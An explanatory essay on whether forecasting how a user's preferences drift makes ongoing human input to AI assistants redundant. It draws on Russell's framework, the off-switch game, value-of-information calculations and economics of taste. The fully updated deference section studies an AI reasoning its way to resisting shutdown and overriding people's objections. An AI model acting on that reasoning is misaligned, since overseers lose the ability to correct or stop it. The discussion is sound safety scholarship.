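# Whether a predictive model of preference drift makes ongoing human input redundant

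## Preference change and what asking people supplies

An AI assistant that answers mail, buys things or books travel for someone needs to know what that person wants in order to choose well. A common argument is that the assistant must keep asking because people's preferences change. The counterargument is that an AI system able to forecast how a person's preferences will change, and in which circumstances, already has the information that asking would supply, so ongoing human input becomes redundant.

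The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another instead of just rating one thing as good. Everyone has many preferences at once, most of them irrelevant to any one decision. A person's *preference state* is what she prefers at a given time among the options relevant to a decision.

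Suppose Ruth lives in Boston, visits a client in Seattle every month, and lets an AI assistant book the trips. She likes the overnight flight home because it costs less and leaves her last evening free for dinner with friends. After her daughter is born, she prefers the morning flight, even though it costs more, because it lands in time for the child's bath. This is *preference drift*, a change in a person's preference state over time, whether gradual or sudden. The *context* is the events, information and options a person encounters between two times that may change her preferences. Ruth's context includes the birth, a colleague's remark about jet lag, and a new direct route.

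*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses "drift" more narrowly, for one of five ways in which preferences change, alongside adaptation, learning, reflection and volition. All five count as drift under the definition above.

Ruth may always have wanted to be near whoever needed her most, in which case only the facts have changed and her preferences have not. Some authors hold that underlying preferences stay fixed in this way while behaviour varies, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four arguments against them. First, explanations that assume real change, through habit or imitation for instance, have often succeeded. Second, behaviour shifts with hormones, blood sugar and age. Third, most people can remember wanting different things as children. Fourth, self-restraint is hard to make sense of unless a person can alter her own appetites.

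The dispute hardly matters for the next booking, since the overnight flight is the wrong ticket either way. It matters more for forecasting. If Ruth has only learned something, her deeper preferences were there all along, and a system can aim at those. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that when a person's values themselves change, the new preferences need not be better informed or more rational than the old ones. If that has happened to Ruth, a forecaster has to predict the change in her values, because knowing what she will learn is not enough.

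People also tend not to announce such changes. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI assistants keep up with a user over months, builds this into its simulated conversations, in which the user mentions a life event but not the new preference. It bases the frequency of changes on 83,024 ratings that 160 real people gave over 13 weeks. Ruth would likewise ask the assistant to put a paediatrician's appointment in her calendar without thinking to add that she no longer likes overnight flights.

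### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. People can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with the wrong objective is dangerous. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles that he proposed instead in his book *Human Compatible*:

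1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Information about human preferences comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell uses both "preferences" and "behaviour" very broadly. In *If We Succeed* (2022), preferences range over lotteries whose prizes are complete futures, so a person who requests a flight expresses only a tiny part of what they prefer. Behaviour includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and inaction. In the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019) podcast interview, he remarks that even a refusal to answer is informative, since the person may be unhappy with the line of questioning.

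The machine asks because of the second principle. If it were certain of the objective, it would have no reason to ask permission, because whatever plan best served that objective would have to be right. A machine that is uncertain about the objective has a reason to check first and to let a person switch it off. A formal model called the off-switch game makes the reason for allowing the switch-off precise. In the interview, Russell gives the example of a self-driving car taking a passenger to the airport. She gets a call that her child is in the emergency room, and she no longer wants to go to the airport.

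Uncertainty makes this difference only if the machine can still receive evidence about the objective, as Russell himself states. Otherwise, it may as well average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as though it were certain. Russell's approach is distinctive because the machine keeps getting information about preferences from people while it works.

If Ruth's preferences never changed, the assistant would learn more about them from each booking she accepted or refused. After some years it might have almost nothing left to learn, and so little reason to keep asking her. Change seems to prevent this because it makes older evidence less reliable. Ruth's choices at thirty are a poor guide to what she wants at thirty-five, so the assistant's uncertainty keeps returning even as her answers reduce it.

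That inference is a natural extension of Russell's scheme, though he tends to present change as a difficulty for it. A 2020 profile in Quanta Magazine describes change as one of the two major challenges he sees, because people's minds change over a lifetime and also in a moment, with a mood or with circumstances that a robot may fail to notice. In *If We Succeed* he asks which version of a person the machine should help, the one of 2022, the one of 2035, or some average. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises the same question as an objection to existing practice, which mostly represents a person by one static reward function, a fixed scoring of outcomes. Choosing which version to help is a separate problem from forecasting, because an assistant could know exactly what Ruth wants now and what she will want in ten years, and still not know which of the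 two to serve when they conflict.

Changing preferences also do not necessarily create lasting uncertainty. The water level in a harbour keeps changing, but a captain with a tide table does not have to measure it. Changes in Ruth's preferences keep the assistant uncertain about her only to the extent that nobody can predict them.

### What a drift model has to get right

A *drift model* would be that table. It is a predictive model that takes a person's present preference state and the coming context and forecasts her later preference state. Write *s*₁ for the present state, *c* for the context and *s*₂ for the later state. In the simplest case the model is a function:

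*s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *c*)

A realistic model would return probabilities over later states instead of a single one. It would also have to allow for doubt about the inputs, which gives

p(*s*₂) = Σ p(*s*₁) · p(*c* | *s*₁) · p(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *c*),

where the sum runs over every present state and every context that the assistant thinks possible. Each of the three factors is something that can go wrong.

The assistant may be wrong about Ruth's original preferences. Perhaps she never liked overnight flights and took them only because her employer's travel policy required them. Even a perfect model of how parenthood changes people can lead to the wrong booking if the assistant starts with a mistaken picture of Ruth.

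A predictive model may be wrong about how a person's preferences change. Suppose most new parents want fewer nights away from home, and the assistant predicts that Ruth, a new parent, will too. But Ruth finds that she sleeps through the night only at the hotel in Seattle, so she wants to keep her night there.

Or it may have the context wrong. The assistant knew about the baby but did not foresee that Ruth's mother would move in to help or that the client would open an office in Boston. Someone could understand Ruth perfectly and still be unable to predict what her mother or the client would do.

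If a model got each part right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right about 73 percent of the time. The real figure could be higher or lower, since errors can cancel or compound. Unlike the other two parts, though, the third is one the assistant can often wait to observe. Instead of predicting in January that Ruth's mother will move in by June, it can see in June that she has and apply the rule then. This spares Ruth a question, but the assistant has to keep watching her life.

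### Kinds of input, and how much "redundant" could cover

A good drift model might replace some kinds of human input more fully than others. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which applies Russell's framework to conversational assistants, distinguishes the user's requests, the assistant's questions, the user's answers and the user's corrections. A request sets the task, and four kinds of input can follow it.

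Ruth can answer a question. *Consultation* means asking a person what she wants and letting the answer affect what the AI does. Ruth can also correct or veto an action without being asked, as when she cancels an overnight flight that the assistant was about to book. She can behave in ways that the assistant notices, for example by declining every evening meeting for a month. Learning about preferences from behaviour, without asking, is *observation*. Finally, she can report after the trip that the forecast was wrong. The report comes too late for that booking, but it is relevant to the drift model and therefore to every later booking.

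The claim that input is redundant then comes in three strengths.

| Kind of input | Fewer questions | Observation only | No further input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Kept, but rarer | Dropped | Dropped |
| Corrections and vetoes | Kept | Kept as evidence only | Dropped |
| Observed behaviour | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Reports of a wrong forecast | Kept | Kept if volunteered | Dropped |

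The weakest claim is hard to dispute, because it requires only that the assistant can sometimes tell what Ruth would answer. A good human secretary asks fewer questions over the years, and nobody thinks this means ignoring the employer.

Observation only is more ambitious, and it leaves unclear whether people keep a veto. An assistant could give up asking questions and still stop whenever Ruth objected. But if it treated her objection only as more behaviour to learn from, it could note the objection and book the flight anyway, provided it was confident enough in its forecast. Someone can accept that questions are unnecessary without accepting that the assistant may override objections.

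On the strongest claim, the assistant starts from Ruth's preferences on some date and takes in no new information about her after that. It uses the model to predict how her preferences will change, and acts on those predictions for as long as it serves her. The model must be accurate about both Ruth and her circumstances, and must stay accurate with nothing to check it against. If the predictions began to fail, the assistant would not find out, even if Ruth cancelled a booking or complained. An argument that establishes the first claim may therefore fall well short of establishing this one.

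### Input as evidence and input as act

All four kinds of input can serve as evidence of what a person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, work this out in a single formalism, which covers comparisons, spoken instructions, physical corrections and even the act of switching a robot off. They treat each as a choice from a set of options, where the person is more likely to pick an option the better it is by her own lights. In the simplest version, the probability that she picks option *a* is

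p(*a*) = exp(β · *r*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β · *r*(*b*)),

where *r* measures how good an option is for her, the sum runs over all the options *b*, and β stands for how reliably she chooses the better one. The options need not be explicit. When Ruth cancels a booking she could have let it stand, and the fact that she did not is informative.

The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to combine Ruth's choice with whatever else it knows. Suppose β is 2 and the assistant thinks the morning flight is equally likely to be worth one unit more to Ruth than the overnight flight or one unit less. If she picks the morning flight, the probability that she prefers it rises from 50 to about 88 percent. If a forecast had already put that probability at 95 percent, the same choice would have raised it only to about 99 percent.

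The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described this competition in his 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*. He asks why it is good for him that what he is served depends on what he says when he sees the menu. The obvious reason is that his response predicts what he will enjoy. He calls this the "predictive" value of choice, and it depends on how reliable the alternatives are. In an exotic restaurant, he may eat better if a friend who knows the cuisine orders for him.

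But Scanlon thinks choice also has what he calls "demonstrative" value. He wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be better at finding something she likes, because the present gets its special meaning from reflecting his feelings and his thought about the occasion. If a friend correctly predicted his selection and bought it for him, the present would lack that meaning, even though it was the same object.

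A similar dispute in medicine concerns patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Some ethicists favour a program that would infer from a patient's own data which treatment she would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes one way of respecting her autonomy as getting the right answer by whatever means, and notes that critics think the means matter too. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* agrees with the critics on one point: a prediction of what the patient probably wants differs in kind from a preference she has formed, reflected on and authorised others to use. That point applies more strongly to Ruth, because she can still speak for herself.

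Input can also be an act that settles or creates what a person wants, as well as revealing it. When Ruth approves a booking, she authorises a charge to her card. A correct prediction that she would have approved is very good evidence, but it does not authorise the charge. People may also sometimes come to prefer a thing by choosing it, in which case there was no finished preference for the assistant to discover beforehand.

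The counterargument is that Ruth's answer would give an assistant no new evidence if its model of preference drift were good enough. One reply is that answering is also an act, and some of what Ruth contributes by answering exists only once she has answered.

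## The argument that a good forecast makes asking unnecessary

Written out in full, the counterargument has five lines and a conclusion:

1. The AI needs human input only as evidence of what people want or will want.
2. Preferences change in a regular way, given a person's present preference state and the context.
3. The AI can learn this regularity and can see the context.
4. So the AI's forecast already contains what an answer would tell it.
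5. Asking has a cost.

Therefore the AI should stop asking.

Line 4 follows, if at all, from lines 2 and 3. The other lines are assumptions, and hardly anyone would dispute the last. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act on their own initiative, proposes judging them partly by how often and when they interrupt. Even a small interruption, such as one buzz of Ruth's phone during dinner, isn't worthwhile if her answer would add nothing to what her assistant knows. If the answer would add a little, whether to ask depends on how bad a wrong booking would be for her.

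The main replies aim at different lines.

| Line | Reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Input matters only as evidence | People form some preferences in the act of choosing, and an answer can also authorise something |
| 2. Change is regular | Some changes may follow no rule that holds from one case to the next |
| 3. The AI can learn the rule and see the context | Some preferences depend on experiences the person has not had, or on ideas nobody has had yet, and current models make forecasting errors |
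| 4. The forecast contains the answer | The rule does not supply the starting state or the context, and acting on a forecast can change the preference it describes |
| 5. Asking has a cost | A wrong guess has a cost too, sometimes a larger one |

### Stable tastes behind changing behaviour

The best support for line 2 comes from economics. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that tastes do not change capriciously and hardly differ between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They thought that when behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes rather than give up and say that people now like different things.

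"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (Stigler and Becker, 1977) relies on a very broad notion of price. It assumes that a household combines the goods it buys with time and skill to produce what it ultimately wants, such as good health or the enjoyment of music. In this account, how much the household wants these things stays fixed, while the cost of producing them varies.

Take a man who listens to more classical music every year. The obvious explanation is that he has acquired a taste for it. Stigler and Becker instead write his enjoyment of music in year *j* as

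*M*ⱼ = *M*(*t*ⱼ, *S*ⱼ), where *S*ⱼ = *h*(*M*ⱼ₋₁, *M*ⱼ₋₂, …, *E*ⱼ).

Here *t* is the time he spends listening, *S* is his skill at appreciating music, and *E* is his education. Each year of listening adds to the skill, which they call a form of "consumption capital", so an hour at a concert gives him more enjoyment than it used to. He therefore produces more enjoyment from music, although his underlying ranking of music against everything else has not changed.

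They treat heroin as the same mechanism in reverse. Each dose lowers the user's later capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin and costs more. If he cuts back on euphoria only a little as its price rises, he ends up taking more heroin and getting less euphoria. Advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them, rightly or wrongly, and so lowers the apparent price of something they already wanted, such as prestige.

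The function *h* is nearly a drift model. Someone who knew *h*, the man's schooling, and how much music he had heard could predict his appetite for concerts next year without asking him.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they defend it as the more useful assumption. They also list things it did not explain, including why blood banks are not responsible for the quality of their blood. One obvious objection is that heroin acts on the brain, so it may well change what the user fundamentally wants. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares a model in which only a person's information changes with one in which prior beliefs can also change, and a third in which fundamental desires can change too. A forecaster could work with any of these models. Line 2 requires change to be regular, and heroin might alter people's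 deepest desires in a way that an addiction nurse could predict.

Fashion is a harder case. Stigler and Becker explain it by a steady desire for social distinction, which people satisfy by adopting the right new thing before others do. This explains why clothes keep changing, but not which clothes will be fashionable next spring. Stigler and Becker remark that style takes a subtle prediction of which novelties others will approve. People with perfectly stable tastes can therefore behave in ways that are very hard to forecast, because their choices depend partly on what everybody else is about to do.

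### Turning a changing preference into a fixed fact

Stigler and Becker treat preferences as fixed and attribute apparent changes in them to changes in prices and skills. A more general approach is to include the context in the preference, which works even if preferences really do change. Suppose the assistant has noted that Ruth prefers the overnight flight. Once her child is born, the note is out of date. If the assistant had instead noted that Ruth prefers the overnight flight when she has no small children and the morning flight when she has one, the note would be true both before and after the birth. Any changing preference can be written in this form, "in context *c* this person wants *x*", and the assistant has to learn a fact of this form only once.

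Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give a formal version. In their model a person judges options by whichever properties are salient to her at the time, and a single stable ranking of combinations of properties lies behind all her judgements. Their example is cake, which can be sweet or not and healthy or not. Someone ranks the combinations as follows:

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > {neither}

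A person who is thinking about both health and sweetness prefers a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one. When she is thinking only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet one. Her preference reverses even though her underlying ranking stays the same. If the model also includes a function that specifies which properties are salient in each context, it entails her preferences in every context.

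Dietrich and List do not think new information explains all such reversals. If it did, a person would need to have assigned a probability beforehand to every outcome that later mattered to her, and she may never have thought of some of them. Their model also allows for a recovering alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he predicts what he would want once inside. He uses a model of his own preference drift to keep its forecast from coming true.

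If contexts are described finely enough, every moment of a person's life is its own context, so any sequence of preferences fits the form "in context *c* she wants *x*". Such a rule only records preferences after the fact and cannot predict them. Dietrich and List consider a similar worry about their own model, that it could explain anything, and reply that it becomes testable once someone adds a definite hypothesis about, for example, which contexts bring which properties to mind.

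An assistant can learn such a rule only if contexts repeat, and many of the important ones do not repeat within one life. Ruth becomes a parent for the first time only once, so the assistant cannot learn from her past how that changes her. It has to learn how parenthood changes people in general, or people like Ruth, and assume that she will be no exception. That assumption would be safer if Stigler and Becker were right that tastes hardly differ between people, but that is the less believable half of their thesis.

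### Fully updated deference

This argument closely resembles what AI safety researchers call the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent that defers to people only because it is uncertain what they want will stop deferring once it has learned all it can.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action but does not know how good it would be for a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, which gives her the chance to switch it off. If she is rational, she will allow the action when it is good for her and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is never worse for her than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

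As the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants shrinks to zero, so does the advantage of waiting for her decision. If the human also makes mistakes, a robot that is certain does better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They also note that their game is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

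*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, examines this possibility. The scores below are invented to make the comparison easier to follow.

1. An AI thinks that one of three utility functions, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, describes what people really want. It gives each a probability of one third, and no single outcome does nearly as well as possible on all three.
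2. It starts to pursue *U*₁ and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It believes that they know what they want, so it drops *U*₁ and is left with *U*₂ and *U*₃ at 50 percent each.
3. It could pursue a compromise, which would score 50 out of 100 whichever function is right. Or it could let the programmers shut it down. People would then pursue what they want by themselves, less skilfully, and score 70. The AI prefers shutdown.
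4. But it could also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one itself. This would score 95.
5. The AI can work all this out in advance. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

In general, the AI prefers shutdown to the compromise when

½*U*₂(*m*) + ½*U*₃(*m*) < ½*U*₂(*v*₂) + ½*U*₃(*v*₃),

where *m* is the outcome of the compromise and *v*₂ and *v*₃ are what people would achieve on their own if *U*₂ or *U*₃ were right. People do not have to be as capable as the AI for this to hold. They only have to aim at the right thing while the AI is still splitting the difference, and they lose that advantage as soon as the AI can find out what the right thing is.

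Arbital argues that designing the AI so that it cannot find out what people want would fail. The AI defers because it believes that people's behaviour reflects what they want, and if that is true, the AI can learn it by watching them. If no observation could reveal this, the AI would pursue the average of what people might want, as Russell himself grants.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Russell as writing that a machine that learns about human preferences "will never achieve complete certainty". This may be true but of little help. In an exchange with Russell that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that an AI can stop exploring before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking. Russell's objection to step 4 is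 better. Continuing to observe people is itself an action, and unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI has a reason to check whether people mind. For example, it might be using scarce resources or standing on railway tracks while it observes. This gives people a say, but only while the AI is unsure what they would answer.

Changing preferences look like a way out, since an AI whose evidence keeps going out of date is never fully updated.

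A drift model removes this way out. Each hypothesis is now a rule for how preferences change, *f*₁, *f*₂ or *f*₃, instead of a fixed ranking of outcomes. Under *f*₁, Ruth wants to be at home whenever her daughter is awake. Under *f*₂, she wants an unbroken night's sleep wherever she can get one, and under *f*₃, she wants whatever her closest colleagues are doing. These rules predict different flight preferences for next year, but each rule stays the same from year to year, and evidence can tell them apart. All five steps then work as before. Once the AI has learned the right rule, a birth or a new job is just an input to that rule and gives the AI no new reason to doubt what it knows about Ruth.

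Forecasting also changes how much an assistant can learn from an objection. An assistant that thinks Ruth's preferences are fixed has to treat her objection as evidence that it has misjudged them. But if it has forecast that she will complain about the new flight in the first week and be glad of it by the fourth, it learns nothing when she complains as expected. If human input matters only as evidence, the assistant then has no reason to change the booking.

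### Whether an end to deference would matter

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argues that fully updated deference is not a strong argument against building uncertainty into AI systems. If the AI is right that people would be worse off, by their own lights, if they shut it down, they have no reason to want the shutdown, so the problem arises only when the AI's belief is false. In Arbital's example, as Vendrov reads it, the belief is false because the AI gave the true human utility function a probability of zero from the start, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero. Supporters of Russell's approach would never recommend such a starting point. Vendrov concludes that the real difficulties are bad starting assumptions and competition, which may lead developers to select for AI systems that get things done over ones with accurate beliefs. He does not claim that Russell's approach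 overcomes these difficulties.

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, agrees with much of this but thinks the argument still shows that uncertainty about what people want does not by itself keep an AI open to correction after it has seen all the evidence. Its designers therefore still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. Many researchers consider such a procedure very hard to write and had hoped that an AI open to correction would make it unnecessary. Christiano allows that there is more room for optimism if the limit is far away.

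The same demanding requirement applies to a drift model. Suppose the assistant considers only rules in which Ruth's preferences depend on her family and work, when they depend mostly on how she has been sleeping. More data will then lead it to the best of these wrong rules and make it more confident in that rule.

Some people would accept an end to deference if the AI knew better. On this view, if an AI reasons at least as well as people do and has worked out what they want, their corrections would make it do worse on average, so it makes little sense to demand the right to correct it forever. Such an AI would also still be learning. If it had put the odds of people desperately trying to shut it down at one in a billion, and they then tried, it would conclude that it had probably overlooked some hypothesis and start looking for it.

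Russell similarly tells Yudkowsky that if an AI's picture of human preferences were slightly off, and people got 99.9 percent of what a perfect picture would have given them, they would probably still do far better than by their own unaided efforts. Yudkowsky answers that if the designers had missed a line of code, the AI would not let them add it later. Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether the AI could end up with a badly wrong model that nobody can correct.

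It is hard to tell from outside whether an AI has better judgment than the people trying to overrule it, because an AI that is wrongly confident of this will behave the same way. People therefore need a way to check before they hand over the decision. For a drift model, the natural test is to compare its forecasts with what people later say they want, which requires asking at least some of them.

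In this dispute, the AI defers because people know something it does not, but there may be other reasons to defer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines deference so that it can include cases in which the AI believes it understands people's future preferences better than they do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an agent that might behave this way. Suppose people ask the AI to shut down in two histories, which differ only in that the AI tries to prevent them from pressing the button in the first. An AI that cared only about what happened afterwards would be indifferent between the two, but an AI that cared about respecting people's preferences would not be, since only the first contains an attempt to get around a request.

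If Ruth's assistant had this disposition, it would cancel the flight when she told it to, even if it had foreseen the call and expected her to regret it. The disposition can go too far. *ARCHES* also gives the example of an AI that runs a city's electricity grid and shuts it down because one person says so.

### What the rule leaves out

Even if line 1 is true and the assistant has learned exactly how Ruth's preferences change, it still needs her current preference state and context to book her flight.

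In line 3 of the numbered argument, the AI "can see" the context. But seeing the context means taking in information about Ruth's life, much of which consists of what she does. So the argument depends on one kind of human input to show that another is unnecessary. It could support the claim that an assistant needs only observation, but not the claim that an assistant needs no further input at all.

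The assistant might start each forecast from its last one, using the prediction for March as the starting point for April. Errors then build up. If each monthly forecast is right 95 percent of the time given a correct starting point, and mistakes are never corrected, the chance that the assistant's forecast of Ruth's preferences is still right after a year is about 54 percent.

Stigler and Becker's explanation of habit illustrates the same point. A shopper who always goes back to the same supplier saves herself the trouble of comparing prices, but the result of her last search slowly goes stale. If a search costs *C*, the item costs *p*, and the price she pays creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase, she should search again after about

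*r* = √(2*C* / δ*p*)

purchases. For a 20-dollar search, a 100-dollar item and a drift of 1 percent, that is roughly every six purchases. She knows the rate of drift exactly, and she still has to look, because the rate does not tell her which shop is cheapest today. A more expensive search makes her look less often. It never makes her stop, unless prices do not drift at all.

An assistant can also cope with drift just by observing the human's actions, without having to predict her next preference. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who play the same game over many rounds, with a human preference that may be different in each round. The assistant learns a policy that maps the action it sees the human take to an action of its own. The model assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant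 cannot influence what the human wants.

Watching has limits too, because Ruth knows things that her behaviour may not show. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew a person's utility function exactly might lack a fact the person has, and so might choose a course the person knows to be disastrous. Ruth may have heard in a corridor that the client is about to cancel the project. Even an accurate drift model of Ruth would not contain that fact, and her behaviour may not show it until the tickets are paid for.

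The easiest way to find out may be to ask her whether the March meeting is still on. The question is about her circumstances, and the model still predicts what she wants, so asking it is not consultation in the sense defined earlier. An assistant that never asked about Ruth's preferences could still need to ask her questions like this one. The alternative is to watch her more closely, for instance by reading her messages, and she might well find that more of a burden than an occasional question about flights.

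## What a question is worth when its answer can be forecast

According to line 4 of the argument, a good forecast already contains whatever Ruth would answer. Forecasts are rarely perfect, so an assistant has to judge how much her answer would still add and whether that justifies interrupting her. Decision theorists measure what an answer adds by its *value of information*, the expected gain from learning it before acting instead of acting on present beliefs.

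Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the measure to assistants built on language models. The assistant gives each possible preference θ a probability *b*(θ), and *U*(θ, *a*) is how good action *a* would be for the user if θ were her preference. If the assistant acts now, the best it can expect is

*V*(*b*) = maxₐ Σ *b*(θ) · *U*(θ, *a*).

If it first asks question *q* and hears answer *y*, its beliefs change to *b*ʸ. The value of the question is

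VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) · *V*(*b*ʸ) − *V*(*b*),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The assistant should ask the most valuable question it can think of if its value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise act.

Suppose an assistant must book one of two flights for Ruth, and booking the wrong one would be equally bad either way. The value of a truthful answer from her is the chance that the assistant would otherwise choose wrongly, times the harm that would do. If a mistake does 10 units of harm, her answer is worth 1 unit when the assistant is 90 percent sure which flight she wants, and 0.1 when it is 99 percent sure. But if the wrong flight would make her miss her sister's wedding, a harm of 1,000 units, her answer is worth 10 units even at 99 percent.

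### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who maximises it. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both follow correctly from their evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

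The proof compares two agents. One learns the answer before acting and can pick the best act for each possible answer, while the other has to pick a single act for all of them. The informed agent could always pick that same act, so it cannot expect to do worse. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that sets taxes to maximise people's total income. If it chooses the best tax regime for each state separately, the total will be at least as high as under the best single regime for the whole country.

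According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, free information adds nothing only if the agent is already certain of the result or would choose the same act whatever the result. The case for making human input redundant relies on the first condition, since it assumes the AI knows what Ruth will say. Under the second, an assistant can also skip a question whose answer it can't predict. If the only morning flight lands at seven, it has no reason to find out whether she would rather land at seven or at half past.

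*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a sweet factory. Today's price of glucose syrup lowers the factory's profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so a planner loses nothing by not asking about it. Today's price of maltose does change the best recipe, so the planner should ask about it.

### Russell's hotel

The robot's choice in the off-switch game is a value-of-information problem too. Let *U* be the action's unknown worth to the human, and give switching off a worth of zero. If she is rational, waiting for her decision gains the robot

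Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

over the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

Russell illustrates this in *Human Compatible* with an assistant that is considering an expensive hotel for its user. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through the example in detail. Suppose the user is Ruth, and the assistant thinks the hotel's worth to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she says yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she says no and gets zero. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once, so the question is worth 8. This equals the average loss that the question prevents, because booking without asking carries a 40 percent chance of choosing a hotel that is worth −20 to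 her on average.

If a forecast narrows the range to between −5 and 25, the average is still 10, but a bad booking becomes less likely and less harmful. The chance of a bad booking is now one in six and the average loss from it is 2.5, so the question is worth only about 0.42. If a forecast puts the range at 5 to 25 instead, the question is worth nothing. The assistant still doesn't know whether Ruth would like the hotel a little or a lot, but it knows she would like it, so her answer wouldn't change the booking.

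The width of the range doesn't determine how much the question is worth. Neth also considers a range from −10 to 90, which is as wide as Russell's. Booking is then worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so the question is worth 0.5 instead of 8. The assistant is just as uncertain about how much Ruth would like the hotel, but booking it is unlikely to be a mistake.

### When the last answer gets old

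In these examples, Ruth's preferences do not change. To add drift, suppose she travels every month and the assistant has to decide about the hotel each time. Her last answer showed that the hotel was worth 10 to her. The assistant's best forecast stays at 10, but it becomes less certain because her preferences may change in ways the assistant cannot predict. Suppose the forecast's variance (the square of its standard deviation *s*) grows by 25 each month until she answers again.

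Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting when the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution. For a rational human and an average of 10, their result reduces to

*s* · φ(10/*s*) − 10 · Φ(−10/*s*),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(*x*) is the probability that it assigns to values below *x*.

| Months since the last answer | Standard deviation *s* | Value of asking again |
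|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 20.0 | 3.96 |

If the time and irritation of answering a question amount to a loss of 0.5 for Ruth, the assistant should wait until the third month to ask her again.

Fully predictable drift is different, because the assistant needs to ask only once. Suppose the hotel's worth to Ruth falls by exactly 1 a month because she is getting tired of it. After ten months it is worth nothing to her, and the assistant stops booking it. Her preference has reversed, but the assistant had no reason to ask again, because it could work out the date of the reversal from her original answer.

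A real drift model would fall somewhere in between. If it predicted most of the change in Ruth's tastes, so that the variance grew by only 5 a month instead of 25, the assistant could wait a little over fourteen months between questions. At 1 a month, it could wait six years. In this example, halving the rate at which the variance grows doubles the wait. Better forecasting lengthens the wait, but the assistant will still need to ask again eventually as long as the variance keeps growing.

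The variance need not keep growing. A person's liking for hotels may vary around a level that the assistant can predict and never move far from it. If *s* never rose above 5, the question would never be worth more than 0.04, which is less than the 0.5 lost by interrupting the person, so a sensible assistant would not ask it. An assistant can therefore stop asking while still uncertain, provided that resolving its *residual uncertainty* (what remains unknown about a preference after the best available forecast) could never improve a decision by enough to justify the interruption.

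Forecasting also affects which questions an assistant asks and when. A birth might add 100 to the variance overnight, as much as four ordinary months, and the question would immediately be worth 0.83. If the drift model includes this effect, the assistant can choose to ask that week. The assistant should also ask more often about close calls. If Ruth had last put the hotel's worth at 30, the assistant could wait about fifteen months before asking again, but if she had put it at 2, asking would be worthwhile within two weeks.

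These sums count only the next booking. An answer would also help with later trips, which can make it worth asking sooner. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* acknowledges the same shortcoming in its method, REVOIR, which looks only one step ahead.

### How well assistants choose their questions

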